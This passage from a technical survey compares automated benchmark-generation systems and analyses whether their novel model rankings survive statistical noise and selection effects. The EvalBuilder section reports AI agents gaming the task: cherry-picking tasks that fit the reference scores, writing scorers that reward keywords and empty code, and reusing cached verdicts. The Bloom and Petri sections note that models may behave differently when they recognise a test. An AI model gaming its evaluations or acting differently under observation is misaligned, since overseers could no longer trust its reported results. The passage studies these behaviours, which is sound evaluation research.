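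The first component accounted for about half of the variation and had positive weights on all the benchmarks listed, so it represents general capability. The second had these main weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by AI agents | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Playing a factory-building game | 0.33 |
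| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning about physics | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The pattern fits Anthropic's focus on agents and programming at the time.

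The component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. The method filled in a model's missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have exaggerated the family resemblance if a Claude model's nearest neighbours were other Claude models.

A newer dataset partly supports the idea that models differ by developer. In the two-factor table of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, four of the five models with the highest values on the second factor are Claude models, and the fifth is Llama 4 Maverick. They interpret the factor as a difference between domains instead of developers. Both interpretations can be true, since a developer that invests in one domain will produce models that lean towards it. But the four Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 is in the top five only for general capability.

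Researchers don't agree on the number of such components. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite one study that found three components in 29 models and another that found a single factor explaining 85% of the variation among 591 models. The *ADELE technical blog* treats these conflicting results as a sign that the test collections don't meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, such as covering most of the relevant abilities.

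Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why general capability dominates. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but a search for novelty would find much more in the second, where a model can be weak at anything its developer neglected. Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the second explanation. It suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that was not in the training data, to see whether scores still follow general capability. AutoBencher is designed to build similar benchmarks, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

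### Comparing models skill by skill

Researchers can also look for hidden patterns by regrouping existing questions. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o solve about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks step by step and name the skill used in each step. They then grouped the questions by skill across benchmarks, which produced 278 groups with at least 100 questions each. Three other models checked a sample of the labels and judged 94.1% of the skills relevant.

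GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of one another, but differed by as much as 20 points on individual skills. Compared with the average of the other two, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18 points better at computing molar mass and 19 points worse at applying constitutional law. GPT-4o was 16.7 points better at identifying traffic signals.

These are the most extreme differences among hundreds of groups, so chance probably inflates them. With 100 questions, the difference between two models' accuracies can have a standard deviation of up to seven points from sampling error alone. However, Gemini's strengths are mostly in mathematics and science and its weaknesses mostly in law, a consistent pattern that chance would be unlikely to produce.

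Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether skill differences between models help predict results on other questions. For each question, they chose the model with the best record on the required skills, based only on the other questions. Compared with using a single model, this raised overall accuracy by up to 3.2 points and accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 3.5 to 6.8 points. The gain is much smaller than the largest skill differences, but it is good evidence that some of them are real. They also report that each model's accuracies by skill on MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.79 or more with its accuracies on benchmarks that include images. This is weaker evidence of differences between models, because a skill that is hard for every model would produce the same correlation.

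Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, applied a similar idea to 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o mini listed the skills that each question needs, and a program merged them into 100. A statistical model then estimated the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = σ(f(α(θ − d) ⊙ q))

θ lists the tested model's mastery of each skill, and d lists the question's difficulty on each skill. The list q contains a 1 for every skill the question needs and a 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, so only the needed skills count. The number α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function f is a small neural network whose output cannot fall when mastery rises, and σ turns that output into a probability.

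Across five training runs from different random starting points, the estimates for each skill correlated at 0.96 on average. The profiles therefore depend little on the random start, but this doesn't show that different questions would produce the same profiles. A rival method without named skills had correlations near 0, and at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated its results to match as closely as possible. Three annotators checked 780 skill-question pairs and accepted 83.6% by majority vote.

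Arda and colleagues also found that a method can predict overall scores well but scores on an individual benchmark much less well. On new questions, the rival method's predictions of overall scores correlated with the actual scores at 0.993, slightly better than SkillEval's 0.989. For IFEval alone, the correlation was 0.718, against 0.966 for SkillEval. The rival method's errors on different benchmarks were in opposite directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall score.

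*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* links every question to a textbook chapter in machine learning or finance, and reports that 12 models differ on individual topics in ways that existing benchmarks miss. Because its questions cover the whole subject, it can show strengths and weaknesses without first searching for a surprising topic. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, and both were among the 12 models, so their results may reflect some self-bias.

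*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares models' answers to different phrasings of the same request and finds that models with nearly equal scores can differ in how reliably they answer. A test that phrases each question only one way may therefore rank two models with close scores differently from another test of the same knowledge.

A detailed comparison can also find similar profiles. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight broad abilities for several AI systems and found that their profiles had similar shapes and differed mainly in overall level. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities for most systems, and planning was among the weakest. If profiles differed only in level, the systems would rank in the same order on every ability, and a search for novelty would find nothing. Moayeri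 and colleagues found differences in much narrower skills, such as computing molar mass, and these differences could easily disappear in an average over a broad ability.

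## Other systems that search for unexpected failures

Many systems besides AutoBencher generate test questions, measure how models perform on them, and use the results to choose what to test next. They differ mainly in whether they look for as many errors as possible, unfamiliar tasks, or tests that reproduce a ranking people already trust. Several of the papers report finding something novel, but few check whether the tests rank models in an unexpected order.

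### Searching for errors

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, present SEA (stochastic error ascent), which searches Wikipedia for facts that one particular model gets wrong. Their copy of Wikipedia has 28.8 million paragraphs, far too many to test one by one. The search has these steps:

1. SEA draws 40 paragraphs from 13 broad subject categories.
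2. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrases them, which gives 25 questions per paragraph.
3. The tested model answers them. SEA marks every paragraph on which the model gets more than half of the questions wrong.
4. Using embeddings, SEA finds the paragraphs most similar in meaning to the marked ones and draws 40 of them for the next round.
5. SEA records which marked paragraphs led to which later ones. If the paragraphs that followed from a marked one have an average error rate below 0.5, SEA stops using it as a guide.

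Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions, and writing them costs about 30 dollars per tested model.

The method assumes that a model's failures have similar subjects. A trial with four models supports this, because the overall error rate barely rose when SEA drew its paragraphs at random.

Song and colleagues compared SEA with AutoBencher on 2,000 questions each. The models' average error rate was 0.38 on SEA's questions and 0.30 on AutoBencher's. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 0.42 and 0.26. The comparison favours SEA because it searched separately for each model's weaknesses, while all the models answered the same AutoBencher questions.

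A higher error rate also doesn't make a test more novel, because novelty depends only on how the models rank. SEA normally gives each model different questions, so there is no shared accuracy vector from which to calculate a novelty score.

Song and colleagues tested seven of the models on one another's questions. The questions from the search against DeepSeek-V3 were hard for other models too, while those from the searches against GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were easier. Rankings based on these question sets would need the same caution as rankings from AutoBencher's safety tests, which made the models they targeted look worse.

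Five students checked 1,000 of SEA's questions and found no wrong answers. This is surprisingly good, since people found wrong answers among AutoBencher's Wikipedia-based questions. The students compared each answer with the paragraph that GPT-4o had used, so they would not have noticed a mistake in the paragraph. They could also have missed questions that are unclear to someone who hasn't read the paragraph.

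Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, use a more elaborate search, which decides after every question whether to explore further or stay close to a known failure. It starts from questions in an existing benchmark. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter then writes a new question, either on a topic unlike those tested so far or as a small variation on an earlier question. To choose which earlier question v to build on, ProbeLLM calculates:

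score(v) = p + β√(ln N / n)

Here p is the share of failures among the questions derived from v, n is the number of those questions, N is the number of visits to the point just above v in the search tree, and β sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried options. Suppose β = 0.5 and N = 14. A question with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.86, while one with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 1.07. ProbeLLM would choose the second, because two tries give only a rough estimate of how often it leads to failures.

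Between 31% and 90% of the generated questions produced errors across 12 models and five starting benchmarks. Huang and colleagues grouped the failures by the question and the kind of mistake. DeepSeek-V3.2's failures on the generated questions formed 10 groups, while its failures on existing benchmarks formed 4. When they grouped failures from both sources together, few groups contained failures from both, and they treat this as evidence of new failure modes.

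The extra groups may partly reflect new subjects instead of new kinds of mistakes, because ProbeLLM is designed to look for topics it hasn't covered and the grouping takes the text of the question into account. A new failure mode also may not be novel in AutoBencher's sense, since every model might fail in the same way.

### Searching for unfamiliar tasks

Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), by Lu, Hu and Clune, keeps an archive of "interestingly new" tasks and rewards difference from earlier tasks instead of errors. One model, called the scientist, looks at a random sample of the archive and proposes a new family of tasks as a Python program. The program contains instructions, several examples and a scoring method, either an automatic check or a GPT-4o judge. The scientist revises the program after seeing how easily the tested model solves the tasks. If the family passes the novelty check,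 the tested model attempts it several times, and ACD records a capability if the model consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and tested model, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new task families in 25 broad groups. About 20% of new proposals were still passing the novelty check at the end of the run. In one surprising result, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but left out the last step when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat".

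In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. Their judgments of GPT-4o's answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 is 1 if the scoring accepts exactly the answers that people consider correct.) The automatic scoring accepted slightly too many answers, and it matched people's judgments less well on very difficult tasks. A wrongly accepted answer to a hard task could therefore look like an unexpected ability.

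ACD's experiments also show how different this kind of novelty is from AutoBencher's. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* reports that Llama 3 8B, given the same 1,330 task families as GPT-4o, succeeded almost only where GPT-4o did. The archive's many new tasks, as varied as cryptography and legal interpretation, therefore produced almost no new rankings of these two models.

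The archive also depends on which model acts as the scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, ACD found 2,873 new task families for GPT-4o in 46 groups, many of them more abstract or creative. Some of this variety reflects the kinds of tasks Claude tends to propose rather than what GPT-4o can do.

Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as ACD on the same budget. They counted failed tasks for ACD but error-prone paragraphs for SEA, so the two counts are not directly comparable. The ratio is also weak evidence of which system is more useful, since ACD covers puzzles, programming and writing that a search of Wikipedia would never reach.

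### New questions and new rankings

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates tests of safety, privacy, false statements and over-refusal (the tendency to decline harmless requests). It uses terms close to AutoBencher's, including difficulty, separability and privileged sources of information, but defines novelty by the distance between the embeddings of new and existing questions. A system that rewards unfamiliar questions can still produce an unfamiliar ranking.

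For most of these tests, SSP-Bench works in two phases. In the first, a language model proposes topics and writes questions from an outside source, such as Wikipedia or a database of real AI incidents. Automatic checks remove questions that are off topic, poorly written or not supported by the source. A small group of models of varying ability answers the rest, and the question-writing model receives data on how hard the questions are and how well they separate the models. By contrast, AutoBencher's search receives only one candidate model's accuracy.

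In the second phase, a larger group of models answers all the questions, and SSP-Bench selects the questions with the best combination of difficulty, separability, novelty and variety. A separate group of models takes the finished test, so the selection doesn't directly affect their results.

On safety, the new ranking of 24 models had almost no relation to their average ranking on nine existing tests. Kendall's coefficient was −0.016, which would give a novelty of about 1.02 if the two rankings were compared directly. Deniz and colleagues traced the disagreement to the existing tests, seven of which measured whether models decline harmful requests and two of which measured whether models' answers contain harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, the coefficient rose to 0.670, and the novelty would fall to 0.33.

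The new questions stayed the same, so about two thirds of their apparent novelty came from averaging old tests of two different constructs. AutoBencher's regression might avoid this problem by giving the two groups of tests different weights, but it wouldn't explain the disagreement. Deniz and colleagues could explain it only by examining the old tests separately.

Some of the surprise remained. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of safe responses fell from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest. On the existing tests, where nearly all models scored close to 100%, the gap between them was only 1.1 points.

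*Data Swarms* (2025), another system for generating test data, comes closer to AutoBencher's definition of novelty. One of its objectives is the distance between the models' scores on new data and on existing data. An ordinary distance grows when every model's score drops by the same amount, a change that leaves a rank correlation unaffected.

### Finding weak areas without writing questions

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of an existing benchmark to look for weaknesses in the model tested. It has a language model describe the capability that each question tests. A program groups questions with similar descriptions and divides each group into smaller ones until it reaches single questions. The language model then describes each group, producing a tree that runs from broad capabilities to very specific ones.

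To find a model's weaknesses, EvalTree works down from the top of its tree of question groups and tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold set by the user. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model answers 20 of 50 questions correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would do this badly only about 0.3% of the time, so the result counts as evidence of a weakness. With 4 correct answers out of 10, the accuracy is the same but the probability is 17%, which is too high to count as evidence. EvalTree reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups also fall below the threshold. Otherwise it continues down the tree, so that it doesn't report "algebra" when the model is weak only at abstract algebra.

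On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that require trigonometry, a difference that a single overall score would not show.

Testing many groups will produce some false alarms, and EvalTree doesn't correct for this directly. However, Zeng and colleagues checked the weaknesses on questions they had held back, and accuracy there was generally below the chosen threshold too. They also simulated results for imaginary models with ten known weaknesses, which is a strong check because nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses. EvalTree recovered the known weaknesses better than two rival methods in most comparisons.

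EvalTree can only find weaknesses that the benchmark already covers, but it can reveal unexpected rankings within that benchmark. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena votes and ranked 64 models separately in each group of requests. In a group about sensitive and ethical communication, two weak models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

AutoBencher would have counted this group as highly novel. When Zeng and colleagues read the requests, they found that many were toxic and that voters tended to prefer models that complied. The surprising ranking came from the voters' preferences, so GPT-4's low rank there was not evidence that it communicated badly.

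### Reproducing a trusted ranking

Other systems try to preserve an existing ranking at a lower cost. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchBuilder, which uses language models to select difficult requests from large collections of real conversations. A language model then judges the answers. The resulting benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, has 500 requests and costs 20 dollars to run. Its results correlate at 98.6% with rankings based on human preferences. If this is a rank correlation, the benchmark's novelty would be only 0.014, which is a sign of success for a system meant to preserve a ranking.

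*EvalBuilder*, a framework by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026), tests whether AI agents can build such a benchmark themselves. It uses two expensive benchmarks as references: SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests them on command-line work. Five models each built a cheap substitute for both.

The building agent receives seven models' scores on the reference benchmark and records of their attempts. It has 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a program that scores the answers. After each round, it sees how well its benchmark reproduces the reference ranking and can revise the tasks or the scoring. Afterward, Zhu and colleagues collect fresh answers from the seven models and from three held-out models that the agent couldn't use during construction.

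They use several measures because one alone can be misleading:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that the new benchmark puts in the same order as the reference. They calculate it separately for pairs of visible models and for pairs with at least one held-out model.
- Spearman's coefficient compares the full rankings.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the new and reference scores, and bias shows whether the new scores are too high or too low overall.
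- The spread ratio shows whether the new benchmark separates the models as much as the reference does.

The last column of the table adds the novelty that each benchmark would have if its ranking were compared directly with the reference:

| Builder and reference | Visible pairs | Pairs with a held-out model | Spearman's ρ | Novelty (1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench | 0.381 | 0.583 | 0.042 | 0.96 |
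| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.297 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench | 0.571 | 0.333 | −0.176 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench | 0.524 | 0.417 | −0.055 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Terminal-Bench | 0.619 | 0.750 | 0.467 | 0.53 |
| GLM-5.2, SWE-bench | 0.550 | 0.591 | 0.190 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SWE-bench | 0.700 | 0.136 | −0.193 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench | 0.550 | 0.318 | 0.137 | 0.86 |
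| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 0.550 | 0.682 | 0.288 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.588 | 0.41 |

Guessing would give a pairwise accuracy of about 0.5, and half of the benchmarks scored below that across all pairs. Even the best correlation, 0.588, is weak evidence of success, because it was the best of ten attempts and two unrelated rankings of ten models would reach a correlation that high about one time in 25.

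The average novelty in the last column is 0.84. This equals AutoBencher's highest reported value, for mathematics, although the two figures come from different formulas. Here the agents were trying to make novelty as low as possible, so the high values are a sign of failure. Zhu and colleagues found several reasons for it in the agents' work:

- DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose nine tasks whose scores happened to match the SWE-bench ranking, then added 31 on which all visible models scored the same to reach the minimum number. The final version ordered 90% of visible pairs correctly on the saved answers but only 55% on fresh ones.
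- GPT-5.4's scoring program for SWE-bench rewarded keywords and signs of code. It gave high scores to answers that contained the right words and an empty function but solved nothing.
- GPT-5.4's program for Terminal-Bench had scoring rules for only some of its tasks. On at least two of the others, all ten models received 0.1 whatever they wrote.
- Claude Opus 4.7's program for SWE-bench stored some earlier verdicts by task and model name, so it could apply an old verdict to a new answer.

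Some of these faults would be hard to notice from the scores alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's SWE-bench substitute had the smallest mean absolute error of all ten benchmarks, 0.030, yet it ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Without a reference ranking, a reader could easily mistake its unusual order for a discovery.

*ArenaBencher* (2025) tries to preserve what a benchmark measures rather than how it ranks models. It asks a language model to rewrite existing questions to test the same capability at a similar difficulty, and to explain how each new question resembles the old one. If the ranking changed after such a rewrite, a change of subject would be a less likely explanation.

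### Tests from a description

Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, starts from a description of a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe its four stages in *Bloom*. A language model first analyses the description and any example conversations. It then invents situations that might lead to the behaviour. In the third stage, it plays the user and simulates any tools while the tested model responds. Finally, a judge model rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour appeared. The main result is the share of conversations rated at least 7.

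Bloom measures a behaviour that the user chooses, so it doesn't search for surprising topics. Anthropic has a separate tool for that, Petri, which explores a model's behaviour more broadly. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

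Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models they had instructed to behave oddly, for example by becoming more and more cheerful. Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. They also rated 40 conversations by hand, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge model. They had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which may have helped Claude Opus 4.1.

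Rankings from Bloom depend on its settings. In a test of whether four Claude models favour themselves when judging, Gupta and colleagues varied how much reasoning the evaluator did. They measured the agreement between the four resulting rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. It was 0.38. For four rankings, this corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of:

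(4 × 0.38 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.17

Two of these rankings would therefore have an average novelty of about 0.83 relative to each other, although the behaviour, the tested models and the method were the same. Four models are too few for a precise estimate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in almost every configuration. Even so, anyone using Bloom to look for novel rankings would first need to repeat the test with different settings.

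Bloom is less suitable for tasks with objectively correct answers, because its judge may not be able to tell whether difficult mathematics or code is right. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) addresses this problem for software engineering. The user specifies the kind of problem, the data sources and the method of evaluation. AI agents then find suitable examples, turn them into programs and run these in a fresh environment. When Bouzenia and Pradel compared the resulting tests with the sources and the specification, 180 of 198 met every requirement. The other 18 ran without errors but did not fully match what the user had asked for. When Codex, a general programming agent, built the tests, only 10 of 200 met every requirement.

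### Comparison of the main systems

| System | Target | Feedback used | Source of answers | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher | Difficulty, separability and an unexpected ranking | One candidate model's accuracy by topic; all models at the end | Wikipedia articles and Python programs | People checked answers and found about 5% wrong |
| SEA | Errors by one model | Which paragraphs led to errors | Wikipedia paragraphs | Students checked 1,000 answers |
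| ProbeLLM | Varied groups of errors by one model | Failure rate of related questions | Web search and Python | People audited questions, grading and groups of failures |
| ACD | Tasks unlike earlier ones | Archive of tasks and the tested model's success | Scoring programs or a GPT-4o judge | Survey on task validity and scoring |
| EvalTree | Weak areas in an existing benchmark | Results on each question; no new questions | The existing benchmark | Researchers wrote the known weaknesses for simulated models |
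| BenchBuilder | Agreement with human preferences and clear separation | None from a search; it selects from existing requests | No fixed answers; a language model judges | None during construction; comparison with human preferences afterwards |
| EvalBuilder | Agreement with an expensive benchmark | Match with seven models' reference scores | Written by the building agent | Researchers inspected selected tasks and scoring programs |
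| Bloom | Frequency of a described behaviour | The tested model's replies during a conversation | No fixed answers; a judge model rates behaviour | Researchers rated 40 conversations |

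## Whether the discovered patterns are real: noise, selection and replication

A model can rank near the bottom of a short test on Fordism through bad luck, even if it knows as much about the subject as its rivals. A search that rewards unexpected rankings will tend to select tests on which this has happened. The best evidence on whether AutoBencher's rankings reflect more than luck is a replication in which people wrote new questions on three of its topics. The replication clearly confirmed only one of the six rank changes that the paper highlights.

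### Why noise raises novelty

A model's accuracy on a sample of questions is about as likely to be too high as too low. The typical size of the error, called the standard error, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the model's true accuracy and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.5 and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.25/50) ≈ 0.07, so a model that can answer half the questions correctly will often score as low as 43% or as high as 57%.

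Errors in novelty don't balance out like this. Random errors occasionally move the models closer to the predicted order, but they usually move them away from it, which lowers the rank correlation. Suppose a new dataset isn't novel at all, and the predictions equal the models' true accuracies. If s is the standard deviation of those accuracies and e is the standard error, the correlation between predictions and test scores is about:

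s / √(s² + e²)

One minus this correlation is roughly the novelty that noise alone would produce. The table gives it for accuracies near 50%:

| Standard deviation of true accuracies | Novelty with 50 questions | Novelty with 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

These figures assume that the models' errors are independent. In practice, models tend to miss the same hard questions, so an unlucky sample lowers all their scores together and changes their order less than independent errors would. An in-sample regression would also fit some of the noise. Even so, a short test of closely matched models can look quite novel without containing any new pattern.

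*AutoBencher* addresses noise by measuring how much its scores vary. With 50 questions, novelty has a standard deviation of about 0.095, and the paper argues that HumanBench's novelty is more than two standard deviations below AutoBencher's. This is true for history and economics but not quite for science, where AutoBencher scores 0.39 and HumanBench scores 0.22, just above the cutoff of 0.39 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.20. A larger problem is that the standard deviation measures only scatter around the average. If noise raises the average novelty by 0.2, scores from repeated 50-question tests will cluster around a value that is 0.2 too high.

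### An easy test that counted as novel

The economics questions that GPT-4 wrote without Wikipedia articles had a novelty of 0.27, about twice HumanBench's 0.13. Yet the median model scored 95.23% on them, and two models answered every question correctly.

The median score matches 40 correct answers out of 42. If the dataset had 42 questions, at least nine of the 17 models answered 40, 41 or 42 correctly, so several of them must have tied and none were more than two questions apart. The standard error for a model at this level is 3.3 percentage points, or about 1.4 questions, so the order of the top half was largely due to chance. The weaker models may have differed more, but a novelty of 0.27 on this test is not evidence of a new pattern.

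*AutoBencher* reports a separability of 0.004 for the dataset, which also indicates that the scores were very close together. This value can't cover all 17 models, because their two perfect scores and median of 95.23% require a separability of at least 0.009. Like the paper's other separability values, it may cover a smaller group of similar models.

AutoBencher's full objective would have kept it from choosing this dataset. With the separability weight of 10, the dataset's total score is 0.27 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.31, far below 1.01 for the questions on Fordism. But people who read only the novelty score would miss this difference.

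### Chance in the published rankings

The published accuracies for Fordism and secret societies probably come from tests of 42 and 43 questions, the smallest sizes that could produce them, rather than from the larger, finished datasets. The paper's margin of error of ±0.10 for novelty in history and economics supports this inference, because it is close to the standard deviation of 0.095 for 50 questions and far from the 0.035 the paper reports for the larger datasets. The accuracies on the Permian extinction include 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44, and a test would need more than 75 questions to produce all four.

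If these sizes are right, we can compare the differences between models with the differences that chance would produce. The table leaves out GPT-Neo-2.7B, an old and very weak model whose low score accounts for almost half of the variation on Fordism. The last column gives the standard deviation for 16 equally good models that each answer their own random sample of questions:

| Topic | Likely number of questions | Standard deviation of accuracies | Expected from chance alone |
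|---|---|---|---|
| Secret societies | 43 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| Fordism | 42 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Permian extinction | More than 75 | 0.101 | At most 0.056 |

On the first two topics, the models' scores differ about as much as those of equally good models would by chance. The models probably aren't equally good, because they all answered the same questions, which should have reduced the differences due to chance, and because their order still resembles their order on MMLU. But chance could easily have moved individual models by many places in the ranking.

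Gemini Pro's result on Fordism shows how far chance can move a model in the ranking. It answered 20 of 42 questions correctly, while Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models that usually rank just above and below it, averaged 24. A model with a true accuracy of 24 out of 42 would get between 20 and 28 answers right about 84% of the time. In the published ranking, that range runs from fifteenth place, with 20 correct answers, to first, with 28.

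The same comparison on all three topics gives stronger results for the other two:

| Topic | Gemini Pro's accuracy | Average of its two usual neighbours | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret societies | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| Fordism | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Permian extinction | 0.26 | 0.42 | At least 2.3 |

A gap of two standard errors in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time for a model chosen in advance. With 17 models to choose from, roughly one such gap is likely on any topic. The drop on Fordism is therefore well within what chance would produce, and the drop on secret societies isn't remarkable by itself.

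All three drops together are harder to explain as bad luck. They amount to about three standard errors. By chance, a combined drop at least that large would occur about once in 740 attempts for one model, or once in 45 after allowing for the choice among 17 models. Gemini Pro probably did have trouble with AutoBencher's questions in general, but the evidence that it lacked knowledge of any particular topic is much weaker.

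*AutoBencher* also reports evidence that its rankings are stable. When GPT-4 wrote three sets of questions from the same description and articles, the models' accuracies had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between sets. But these correlations use accuracies rather than ranks, so a single very weak model such as GPT-Neo can make them high even if the other models change order. The sets may also have asked about many of the same facts, since they used the same articles. The high correlations show that GPT-4 writes consistent tests from a given article, but another question writer might produce a different ranking.

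### Choosing the best of twenty topics

AutoBencher tries about 20 topics and keeps the one with the highest score. A topic can score highly because it meets the objective well or because errors happened to raise its score. Both probably helped the chosen topic, so its score is too high on average, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a study of systems that propose changes and keep the one that scores best, gives a formula for the expected overstatement:

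(1 − h²) × σ × κ

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the share of the variation in those scores that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates, κ is about 1.87. Another term averages zero if the questions used for selection are fresh.

Suppose AutoBencher selected topics by novelty alone, and all 20 topics were equally novel. Then h² would be 0, and with 50 questions per topic, the measured novelty of the top-scoring topic would be too high by 0.095 × 1.87 ≈ 0.18. If real differences between topics were as large as the noise, the error would fall to about 0.13.

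AutoBencher also selects topics for difficulty and separability, so selection inflates novelty less than it would if novelty were the only criterion. With 50 questions, the standard deviation of separability is 0.022, or 0.22 after multiplying by its weight of 10. If the errors in the three terms are unrelated, separability accounts for about four fifths of the noise in the total score, and the winner among 20 equally good topics would have a novelty score only about 0.07 too high. This is a small part of the average gain of 0.27 that AutoBencher reports, so the small number of questions probably matters more than the choice among topics.

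Selection can also exaggerate a result when there is only one candidate. Suppose researchers report a dataset only if its measured novelty reaches a threshold. If the dataset's true novelty is 0.1 below that threshold and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, it will pass only about 16% of the time, but when it does, its measured novelty will be about 0.15 too high on average. Readers who see only the reported datasets will therefore overestimate their novelty.

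A similar selection occurs within each ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that among models with the same true performance, scores near the top of a leaderboard tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low. This bias most affects results such as OpenChat-3.5's first place on Fordism and Gemini Pro's sixteenth place on secret societies.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again each time. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks makes the method work better for nearly tied models, and a correction adjusts the results to the full number of tasks. The two leaders had tied at 79.2%, which the method lowers to 78.3%. Each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-place model came first in 26%. Their plausible ranks ran from first to sixth,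 and 13 models were too close to separate.

AutoBencher's tests are about a tenth as long as SWE-bench Verified. For closely matched models, the expected inflation in the leader's score is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. A 50-question version of SWE-bench Verified with the same models would therefore overstate the leader's score by roughly √10 × 0.9 ≈ 2.8 points.

The simplest remedy is to test the models again on new questions. Xu and colleagues tested their correction by ranking models on one half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top-ranked model's scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this difference to 0.73 points.

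In AutoBencher's final step, GPT-4 writes 300 to 500 new questions on the selected topic. Luck with the first 50 questions doesn't carry over to the new ones, and the larger number reduces the effect of noise on novelty. But the published rank changes seem to rely on small tests for two of the three topics, so they may not have benefited from this step. The new questions would also share any bias in how GPT-4 writes.

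### The same topics with questions by people

To check for such a bias, the researchers had people write new questions. *AutoBencher* says that crowdworkers wrote them, given the topics and access to Wikipedia. The paper's first version, which reports identical results, says that one of its authors wrote the questions. This discrepancy matters because an author would have known which rankings to expect. The instructions required about 50 questions per topic, all challenging and answerable by an expert.

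The table shows what happened to the six highlighted results:

| Model and topic | Usual rank | Rank on GPT-4's questions | Rank on people's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, Fordism | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini Pro, secret societies | 6 | 16 | 8 |
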